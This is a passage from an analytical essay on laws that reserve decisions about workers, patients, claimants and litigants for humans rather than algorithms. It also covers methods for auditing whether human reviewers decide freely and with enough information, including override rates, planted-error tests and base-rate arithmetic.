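The directive's lack of an exception for urgency could cause trouble. If a courier's account logs in from Lyon and Lille within five minutes at 3 a.m., someone may have stolen her password. The Montréal clause might allow the platform to act without waiting for a human, but the directive would require someone on duty to suspend the account. Uber can afford a night shift, but a local delivery app with 80 couriers would probably look for a milder step that doesn't count as a restriction, such as asking her to confirm a code.

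The directive allows software to manage most of a courier's working day. A platform may assign orders and set prices automatically, as long as it explains the main parameters and monitors the effects on workers. This seems sensible, since it leaves reviewers time to examine dismissals properly. If the platform refuses to pay for a finished job, it must give written reasons, but a person has to make that decision only if it harms the courier as much as a suspension would.

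The directive is less clear about how much the human being must do. Under Article 10(2), the people who oversee the systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Article 10(5) doesn't repeat these conditions for the person who closes an account. A platform could therefore argue that any employee can make the decision, even one who confirms forty suspensions an hour. A court would probably reject this argument, because the directive aims to strengthen workers' protection and token human involvement already fails to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

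The platform must also give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, it has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. These deadlines can conflict, because a courier who asks for a review on day 10 may not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision. The article on review excludes "business users", so some self-employed people who offer services to consumers through a platform have no right to a review, although a person must still make the decision.

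Data-protection authorities enforce these provisions and can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest limit, which is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Workers can also claim compensation.

The directive protects few people so far because it takes effect through national laws. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) in EUobserver. 444's Hungarian news article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, had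 not published a draft by late November.

EU directives don't impose duties on companies directly, so a courier in Berlin generally can't rely on this one against a private platform until Germany writes it into national law. Until then she has to use Article 22, which has exceptions. The European Commission can send a late government a formal warning and then take it to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in protecting whistleblowers. Human Rights Watch suspects some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have asked for changes.

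On the day of the deadline, the Commission said the directive gives workers access to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. For account suspensions, the directive goes further and requires a person to make the decision, not just review it afterward.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly half of those who had lost an account through an algorithm's decision were later cleared. This suggests that human reviewers would often have had mistakes to catch, though the survey can't show how many they would have caught in advance, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

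### Employees in Italy

Italy's decree on platform work bans dismissals decided by an algorithm, as Weisz (2026) explains in *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali, decreto e subordinazione*. A separate Italian rule allows only a person to limit or close an account, according to *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* in NT+ Lavoro, a service for employment lawyers.

The other rule, Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, applies to ordinary employers that use AI. It has been in force since 23 October and covers final decisions to hire someone, to change or end their employment, to discipline them or to assess their performance. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), the employer may not base these decisions solely on automated processing and must ensure "effective and independent human decision-making". Employees can't waive the requirement,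 even by consenting to an automated decision.

If an employer breaks the rule, its decision is void. Under Italian employment law, a void dismissal normally entitles the employee to reinstatement and back pay. This helps her more than a fine would, since fines go to the state. For example, drivers would receive none of the €825 million fine that the Dutch authority wants to impose on Uber.

The remedy works badly for hiring, however, because declaring a rejection void doesn't give the applicant a contract, and declaring an appointment void would take the job away from the person who got it.

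Article 41 also excludes the search for and selection of candidates, even when software rejects someone at that stage. In *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, an analysis for the Italian labour-research centre ADAPT, Emanuele Dagnino accepts that this is pragmatic, since screening is one of the main uses of AI in recruitment, but finds it hard to justify in principle, because an applicant loses the job whether software rejects her in the first round or the last. He asks whether an employer could let software eliminate all but two finalists and then have a manager choose between them on the AI's recommendation. With 300 applicants, software would in effect have decided 298 cases.

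Dagnino also sees a weakness in the decree's use of two expressions, "decisione definitiva" and "decisione finale", which both translate roughly as "final decision". An employer might argue that the second means only the last stage of a process, so software may decide the earlier stages of a dismissal.

Dagnino considers the ban a modest addition to Article 22 of the GDPR, which already prohibits most of these decisions. Its main effect is that an employer can no longer argue that automation was necessary for the employment contract. This could matter more if the EU loosens the GDPR's exception for contracts, and Dagnino sees the decree as a possible barrier against such changes. The ban binds only employers, so it doesn't protect a freelance translator whose client drops her on an algorithm's recommendation.

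In Italy, the lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano warns in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) that a human signature under the algorithm's decision won't be enough, and that the company must be able to show who assessed the case and who decided it. The transport union FAST Confsal similarly says in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026) that the person deciding must be able to depart from the system's proposal. Employees can also ask for an explanation of the decision and of how far the AI system contributed to it, but Di Stefano thinks it is unclear whether job applicants have this right too.

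### Discipline and dismissal in California

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses" Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill in 2025. According to an article in the National Law Review, a human reviewer must evaluate the decision and corroborate it with other information, such as personnel records, performance evaluations and peer reviews. An employer may not use a system if the reviewer can't verify its output independently.

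This duty to corroborate would improve on the British regulator's example of the late worker, because his manager would have to look beyond the clocking-in data and might find a note from his supervisor about the cancelled bus route.

Corroboration has limits. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer as slow, and the manager finds two earlier warnings in her file. If the same system triggered those warnings, they add no independent evidence. A reviewer asked to corroborate an accusation may also look harder for facts that support it than for facts that don't. Always letting the employee give her own account first would help.

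Employers must tell employees when an automated system played a part in a disciplinary decision, and employees can ask for a description of the data it used about them. The National Law Review article mentions a ban on retaliating against employees who make such requests, but no penalties and no way for employees to waive human review. A waiver would probably be invalid, since California's Civil Code prevents private agreements from overriding a law made for a public reason.

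### Health insurance and medical care

Before an American health insurer pays for an expensive treatment, it often checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on this ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issue, may decide. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

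The law sets out what the clinician must consider because insurers had long employed doctors to sign denials. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if the figures are right, a law that required only a doctor's signature would not have changed this practice.

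California's rule has no waiver for patients, and few would want one, since insurers can generally still let software approve treatment. Regulators can fine insurers that break the rule, and a health plan that breaks it wilfully commits a crime.

Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Nebraska forbids using an AI system as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent medical judgment. Texas has the strictest wording. It bars the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". A tool that recommends a denial to a doctor would probably be lawful in Nebraska, but in Texas a patient could argue that it had partly made the decision.

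These laws don't stop software from refusing a claim for other reasons, such as a policy exclusion or a missing form. They also don't protect most Americans who have insurance through work, because about two-thirds of those workers belong to plans that their employers fund themselves, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules.

Article 7 of Italy's general law on AI, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), allows AI systems to support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. FNOMCeO, the national federation of doctors' professional bodies, drew its members' attention to the article in *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025). The article sets no penalty, so a patient would have to rely on the ordinary rules on malpractice and professional discipline.

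### Judges

When courts use AI, Article 15 of the same Italian law reserves for the judge every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling to issue. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising court services and for administrative work.

The rule covers more than the final decision. Suppose software assesses two witnesses to a car accident as 80 and 35 per cent reliable, and a judge accepts the figures and writes the judgment herself. She has made the final decision, as the Montréal clause requires, but she has let the software assess the evidence, which Article 15 prohibits. This prohibition partly answers Raso's point that whoever acts last may have little influence on the result. But it would be hard to enforce, because nobody can easily tell from a judgment how the judge came to believe a witness.

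The parties can't waive the rule, since the article makes no exception for their consent. It sets no fine for breaking the rule. Someone who suspects that software decided the case would have to appeal, and a judge who let software decide could face disciplinary proceedings.

### Canadian government decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to the Montréal wording because it requires that a human make "the final decision". It is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. Federal departments have had to comply with it since April 2020, but provinces and cities don't have to.

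A department must fill in a questionnaire about each system that makes or supports decisions about people, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, for systems with little impact and only brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for systems with very serious, irreversible effects. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV, where effects are at least difficult to reverse, people must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision. The affected person can't waive this.

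The questionnaire produces an impact score, and a system above 50 per cent reaches Level III. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for its safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, the score is reduced by 15 per cent. A system with a score of 56 per cent would therefore fall to 56 × 0.85 = 47.6 per cent, which puts it at Level II, where software could make the final decision. The safeguards may well reduce mistakes, but they don't make a wrongly refused benefit any less serious for the family that needed it, so a test based on impact shouldn't let them lower the score.

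A department that ignores the Directive faces internal management measures but no fine. An affected person can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but a breach of internal policy doesn't automatically overturn it.

### Laws that require less

Colorado's SB 26-189 lets software make the initial refusal. The organisation must then explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the affected person can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable", as Legal 500 summarises it. If Amina, the refused housing applicant, lived in Denver, the landlord could argue that keeping a flat empty during the review would cost too much. Colorado's exception therefore depends on what a review costs the organisation, whereas the Montréal exception depends on time and circumstance, which at least bear on whether a person could have decided.

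The court order that limits enforcement in Colorado also bars the attorney general from later acting against organisations for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. That request is due within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. A landlord who refuses to review a case in January 2027 may therefore never face a penalty, even if the law survives.

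California's privacy rules let people opt out of automated technology in significant decisions. Those who do nothing effectively waive a human decision, which is the reverse of the Italian rule for employees. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified human reviewer, who must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Narrower exceptions cover some employment decisions. Fines are about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation was intentional.

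The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies stricter duties to "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and public bodies use for hiring, credit scoring, benefits and justice. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

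Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to decide each case. A benefits agency could comply by letting software refuse every flagged claim while a trained manager monitored the system and could stop it, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit those refusals. An organisation also cannot avoid Article 14 by having a person sign each decision. According to another article in the National Law Review, a system for recruitment or discipline may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

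The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in a hundred. In practice they look at the same two blurred photographs and tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check helps less than that.

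EU or national law can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. A separate provision, which already applies, prohibits decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match from a live police facial-recognition system.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most high-risk duties, including the two-person check, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the preamble, the European Union (2026) explained that technical standards and national supervision weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

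### The models compared

| Law | Decision covered | Who must decide | Can the affected person waive it? | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract | A human being | No | Fines up to the GDPR's limit; compensation |
| Italy, Decree 179, Article 41 | Final decisions on hiring, changes to a job, discipline, assessment and dismissal | A person with effective and independent power | No | The decision is void |
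| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Discipline and dismissal | A reviewer who corroborates the output | Probably not | No specific penalty in the published summary |
| California's medical-necessity rule | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | A licensed, competent clinician | No | Fines; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |
| Italy, Law 132, Article 15 | Every judicial decision on law, facts, evidence and rulings | The judge | No | Appeal; possible discipline |
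| Canada's Directive | Federal decisions at Levels III and IV | A human | No | Internal measures; possible court review |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Adverse consequential decisions | Software may decide; a person reviews on request where commercially reasonable | Yes, by not asking | Action by the attorney general, currently restricted |
| California's privacy rules (from January 2027) | Significant decisions by businesses | A person if someone opts out, or on appeal | Yes, by not opting out or appealing | Fines per violation |
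| EU AI Act, Article 14 (mostly from December 2027) | Use of high-risk systems | Nobody in particular; people must be able to oversee the system | No | Fines up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) (from December 2027) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Two people must confirm the match | No, but lawmakers can make exceptions | As for Article 14 |

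## What makes the person's decision free, and how can that be checked?

Laws that reserve a decision for a person rarely explain how anyone could tell whether she really made it. Italy's decree on AI at work requires "effective and independent" decision-making, but a manager who confirms every dismissal the software proposes would probably describe her own decisions that way. The Montréal Declaration's word is "free", which suggests that nobody put improper pressure on the person deciding. Nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind. But most of the pressure on her comes from the way the organisation arranges her work, and an inspector can observe that. On this approach, her decision is free if:

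1. she has the authority to depart from the system's output, and a practical way to do it;
2. she has time to consider the case;
3. disagreeing with the system costs her no more than agreeing with it;
4. she knows what her role is;
5. she decides before the decision harms the affected person.

These conditions mostly follow the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Canada's privacy commissioner proposed the text with 13 co-sponsors, including the French, Irish and South Korean data-protection authorities. The resolution is not binding, and the authorities only "urge" organisations to appoint reviewers with enough competence, training and resources. The US Federal Trade Commission, the main federal regulator of consumer privacy, abstained, and the text gives no reason. The abstention has no legal effect, but it weakens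 the case for treating the resolution as a shared standard, because many of the companies that sell these systems are American.

The Assembly lists six considerations: the reviewer's agency, the clarity of her role, her knowledge and expertise, her resources, the timing of her involvement, and the way the organisation evaluates her. Knowledge and expertise mainly determine whether a decision is informed, while the other five concern whether it is free. Under the resolution, "some or all" of the considerations "may" affect whether oversight is meaningful, so an organisation could neglect one and still claim to follow the resolution. The five conditions above are stricter because a decision has to meet all of them. For example, a caseworker who has an hour for each file but no power to reverse a refusal is not making a free decision.

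The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses a shorter list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It comes from Sterz and colleagues, who argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access (the relevant knowledge), self-control, and fitting intentions. The EDPS interprets self-control as agency, meaning the person can override the system when she should. Fitting intentions are a useful addition to the Assembly's list because a reviewer can be entirely free and still not care what happens to the claimant.

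### Authority and the cost of disagreeing

Reviewers need to know how to override the system as well as have permission to do so. Most organisations can produce a document that gives permission. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a guide for organisations that the Dutch data-protection authority put out for consultation in March 2025, describes a manager who lacks the knowledge. A monitoring system emails her that an employee is underperforming. She sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown her how to change anything in the system.

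Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system logged every change, and a trainer told staff not to correct the profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". According to the EDPS, some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

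The ministry may have had a good reason to log the changes, since advisers can be biased or do favours for people they know. But advisers had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the system. Nevada's planned tool for unemployment-benefit rulings has the same flaw. The Global Privacy Assembly comes close to this mistake by recommending that reviewers document their decisions "particularly" when they reject the system's. An organisation could avoid the problem by asking reviewers for two sentences of reasons in every case.

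In May 2026 the EDPS published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, although it isn't a formal test of compliance. It asks whether the reviewer's job description explicitly mentions overriding the system, and whether she can halt the whole system without reprisal if she suspects a general fault. Both are easy to verify. The checklist also suggests a formal procedure, with a tie-breaker, for cases where the reviewer disagrees with a high-confidence output, but if a senior manager settles only those cases, the reviewer loses the final decision only when she disagrees with the software. It would be better to also send the manager a random sample of the cases where she agrees.

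Punishing mistakes also discourages overrides. If a caseworker pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, her manager can see who made the mistake. If she refuses an honest claimant instead, the claimant may never appeal, and if he does, she can blame the software. A cautious caseworker will therefore confirm flags even if her manager never tells her to. The Assembly's answer is to evaluate reviewers on whether they worked diligently, whatever the outcome. The Dutch authority's draft similarly recommends that organisations check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes.

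### Role, intentions and timing

The Assembly distinguishes three roles for a reviewer. She may assess a decision the system has made, accept or change its recommendation, or treat its output as one input among many. If the benefits agency doesn't specify which, two conscientious caseworkers can treat the same claim differently. Suppose the housing-benefit claimant explains that the extra money in her employer's records was back pay for work she did last year. One caseworker thinks his job is to check the software's figures, and he confirms the refusal because they are correct. His colleague thinks her job is to decide the claim, as the Montréal clause requires, so she considers the explanation and pays.

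Intentions are harder to observe, but instructions and incentives are good evidence of them. The Dutch draft describes a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if those reviewers have plenty of time and full power to override the software, the firm has told them which outcome to favour. Reviewers may also favour their company without being told to. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, which the EDPS summarises, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with a system's recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

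The direction of the overrides can reveal this kind of pressure. If reviewers at an insurer override the software 60 times in a month, and 58 of those overrides turn a payment into a refusal, the insurer should have to explain the pattern. There may be an innocent explanation, such as software that approves too many claims.

A reviewer is under less pressure to agree with the software if she sees the case before the decision takes effect. Suppose the agency stops payments as soon as the software flags a claim, and a caseworker looks at the file three weeks later. To restore the payments, she must reverse a decision her employer has already carried out and admit that the agency left someone without rent money by mistake. Confirming the flag requires no such admission. The Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get a remedy only after the decision has affected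 them, and the UK regulator's draft criteria also require the reviewer to act while she can still change the result.

### Time to read the file

Arithmetic can help show whether a reviewer has enough time. Suppose the agency gives a caseworker 240 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. If a file takes 12 minutes to read, she can read at most 40 and has to approve the other 200 flags unread. Breaks and the time spent approving those flags reduce the number she can read further. The agency would need at least six caseworkers to read every file.

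She could read 40 files properly or spend two minutes on every file, but neither choice makes her 240 decisions free. Reading 40 properly helps at least some people. Spending two minutes on every file looks fairer, but it may help nobody if the claimant's explanation is on page nine.

The Dutch authority thinks the ideal review time depends on the decision. It suggests timing reviewers over several trial runs, with invented files if necessary. An organisation can then work out the daily limit from the reading time. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after emotionally demanding cases. A limit protects reviewers only if someone has measured the reading time first, because even a quota of 240 claims a day counts as a maximum workload.

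Managers can add to the time pressure by setting targets. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices. Officials were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many issued them without a proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

### The Cigna doctors

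The best-known example of people signing decisions without time to think about them is at the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Its software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

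Cigna issued 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, they would take one doctor 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of work. At 12 minutes each, they would take 60,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 190 doctors working full-time for two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

The system's creator, a former paediatrician, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and said that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Reviewing a denial in the usual way could indeed cost a few hundred dollars, often more than the claim was worth. But Cigna had previously dealt with that problem by paying the small claims without a review. An organisation that can't afford to consider its refusals properly can usually approve the requests instead.

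A list also can't take account of a patient's circumstances. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

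Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. It did not respond to detailed questions about the figures. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal employee benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

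Patients brought that lawsuit in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. But he let some of them continue with the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in members' interests. The plans promised that a medical director would decide on medical necessity. According to Courthouse News, the judge considered that counting a medical director's push of a button as such a decision "conflicts with the plain language of the plan". This gives some support to the view that a human decision requires more than a signature. However, the judge had to assume at that stage that most of the patients' allegations were true, and no court has yet ruled on what Cigna's doctors did.

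The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. In August the two sides had proposed a timetable for arguing about this until March 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Another class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

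### What an organisation's records can show

An affected person can rarely find out how much thought went into a decision. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) records that all six plaintiffs suing Cigna said PxDx had processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer replied that patients always get a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and that three of the plaintiffs had no such letter. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge ruled that they couldn't sue over the use of PxDx. Only the organisation has the evidence of how a decision was made, so regulators have to be able to demand it.

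The Dutch authority has begun to do this. It published the final version of its guide in July 2025, as it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), and then cited the guide in an explanatory letter to the Dutch tax administration about software that selects taxpayers for checks. One concern was that staff did not always play a meaningful part after the software had selected someone, or that the tax administration could not yet show that they did. The authority asked for a plan, by 1 December 2025, for testing the software against the legal requirements. The guide has no legal force, but the regulator uses it, so an organisation that ignores it may have to explain why.

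Written reasons are the most obvious record of how a person decided. A useful reason mentions something that the system's output didn't contain. "Income mismatch confirmed" only repeats the flag, whereas "employer confirms the March payment was back pay" shows that the caseworker contacted the employer. The EDPS suggests that auditors read a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10 per cent, including both favourable and unfavourable decisions. Reasons are weaker evidence now that a language model can write a specific and plausible one in seconds, so auditors should check some against the file or by ringing the employer.

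Review times can show that a reviewer did not consider a case, but they are weaker evidence that she did. She cannot read a file in four seconds if it takes 12 minutes to read, but a file left open for 20 minutes may have been open while she was at lunch. Averages can also mislead. If she spends 12 minutes on each of 39 files and clicks through the other 201 in another 12 minutes, her average is still two minutes per file. The agency should therefore report how many files a reviewer closed faster than anyone could read them, which in this case would be 201 out of 240.

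### Why a 2 per cent override rate proves nothing by itself

Many organisations already know how often their reviewers depart from the system. In its draft, the Dutch authority calls this a simple measure and a starting point for further investigation. If caseworkers overturn only 2 per cent of the software's flags, they may be rubber-stamping, or the software may be very good. The table shows three offices that each handle 1,000 flagged claims. A flag is wrong if the claimant was honest and the agency should pay.

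| | Wrong flags | Wrong flags that caseworkers overturn | Correct flags that caseworkers overturn | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Office B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| Office C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

Office A's caseworkers make no mistakes. Office B's miss 80 honest claimants. Office C would make half as many mistakes if the software decided without its caseworkers.

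The override rate is the same in each office because it combines three quantities. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For Office B this is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.02. An organisation that knows only the override rate can't work out any of the other three.

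The override rate becomes informative once the organisation knows the software's error rate. To estimate that, the agency could ask experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of 200 flagged claims from scratch, without telling them that the software had flagged them. If they would pay 20, the software is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Reviewers who override it in 2 per cent of cases then catch at most a fifth of its errors, and fewer if some of their overrides are mistakes. The estimate is rough, because experienced caseworkers also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

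The Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS reasonably asks whether officers are exercising their own judgment. The agreement rate alone can't settle that, because it would be a good result if the system were wrong in one case in twenty and officers caught exactly those cases, but alarming if the system underestimated the danger in one case in five.

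An override rate is also a bad target. If managers require reviewers to overturn at least 5 per cent of outputs, reviewers who are short of time will overturn a few borderline cases to reach that number. Office C is an example of what can result.

### Inserting errors on purpose

The most direct check is to give reviewers some cases in which the system's output is wrong, without telling them which ones. The Assembly calls this "secret shopping", after the practice of sending pretend customers into shops to test the staff. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags at unpredictable moments. The screener learns immediately whether she spotted the weapon. The technique was designed partly to keep screeners alert, because people who almost never see a threat tend to stop looking for one.

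Suppose the benefits agency creates 30 files in which the flag is plainly wrong, for instance because the software confused two people with the same name. It mixes them into the caseworkers' normal work over a month and makes sure none leads to a real payment or refusal. The caseworkers overturn 9 of the 30 flags, catching 30 per cent of the errors.

Thirty cases is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true catch rate (by Wilson's method) runs from about 17 to 48 per cent. The agency can be fairly confident that its caseworkers miss more than half of such errors, but it can't tell whether they catch one in five or two in five. If it inserted 300 errors and they caught 90, the range would narrow to about 25 to 35 per cent. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If six caseworkers got five files each and one of them caught all five of hers, the result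 would depend heavily on her and be weaker evidence about the office as a whole.

If the software is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 claims it flags, a catch rate of 30 per cent means that 70 honest claimants are refused after a human decision, though the number could be anywhere from 52 to 83. If the agency's override rate is 2 per cent, caseworkers can't be catching more than 20 of the 100 errors, so the number refused is probably near the top of that range. One likely reason for the lower catch rate is that invented errors are easier to spot than real ones.

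The test also has to include correct flags. Otherwise, a caseworker could get a perfect score on the 30 errors by overturning every flag, even though doing the same with real cases would mean paying people the system had correctly flagged for fraud.

Testing can itself make reviewers less free. The Dutch draft warns that monitoring may make them less willing to question the algorithm openly. If the agency disciplines the caseworkers who missed the errors, the others may start overturning flags to protect themselves, or try to guess which files are fake. The agency should tell staff that it runs these tests, give them feedback on what they missed, and treat a poor result first as evidence about how it has organised the work.

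A second test can help find the cause of a poor result. The agency could give the same caseworkers 30 new errors of the same kind, with 12 minutes for each file instead of two. If they now catch 21 instead of 9, the difference is too large to be luck, and they evidently lacked time. If they still catch about 9, the agency could ask them to judge another set of files anonymously, with no effect on any claim. Caseworkers who spot the errors anonymously but sign the refusals at work are probably afraid of the consequences of disagreeing. If they still miss the errors, more freedom won't help them, and the agency should look at what they know about the claimant and the software.

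## What makes the person's decision informed?

A caseworker with an hour for each file and full authority to pay can still refuse an honest claimant because she doesn't know enough. To make an informed decision, she needs the facts of the case, including any the software never received, such as the back pay that explains the housing-benefit claimant's income mismatch. She also needs to know what a flag means, how often flags are wrong, and what a refusal would do to the claimant. Even thorough training on the software can leave her knowing too little about the people whose claims she decides.

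### What a flag means

Suppose 10,000 people claim housing benefit and 100 of them commit fraud. The agency's software flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims, along with 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, about 15 per cent, are fraudulent. A caseworker who sees only the words "high risk" can't know this. If she has heard that the software catches 90 per cent of fraud, she may assume that a flagged claimant is 90 per cent likely to be a fraudster. But that figure is the share of fraudsters whom the software flags, and she needs the share of flagged claimants who are fraudsters. The label has some basis, since a flagged claimant is about 15 times as likely to be committing fraud as the average claimant, but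 the flagged claimant is still probably honest. If the caseworker confirms every flag, she refuses 495 honest people along with the 90 fraudsters.

The mistake also distorts how she interprets everything else in the file. Suppose the claimant hasn't answered a letter, and that silence is four times as common among fraudsters as among honest claimants, whatever triggered the flag. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of fraud by four. The odds were 90 to 495, so they become 360 to 495, a probability of about 42 per cent. A caseworker who applies the same rule but starts from 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, ends up at 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

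Knowing the software's error rates isn't enough either, because the share of flags that are right also depends on how common fraud is. In a city where 1,000 of 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 900 of those and 450 honest ones, so 67 per cent of its flags would be right. A supplier that tested its product there could truthfully advertise that figure, but it would mislead caseworkers in places where fraud is rarer. The agency has to check a sample of its own flagged claims, and repeat the check when the pattern of fraud changes. It could then print a sentence on each file such as "about 3 in 20 claims with this flag are fraudulent", which is harder to misread than "high risk".

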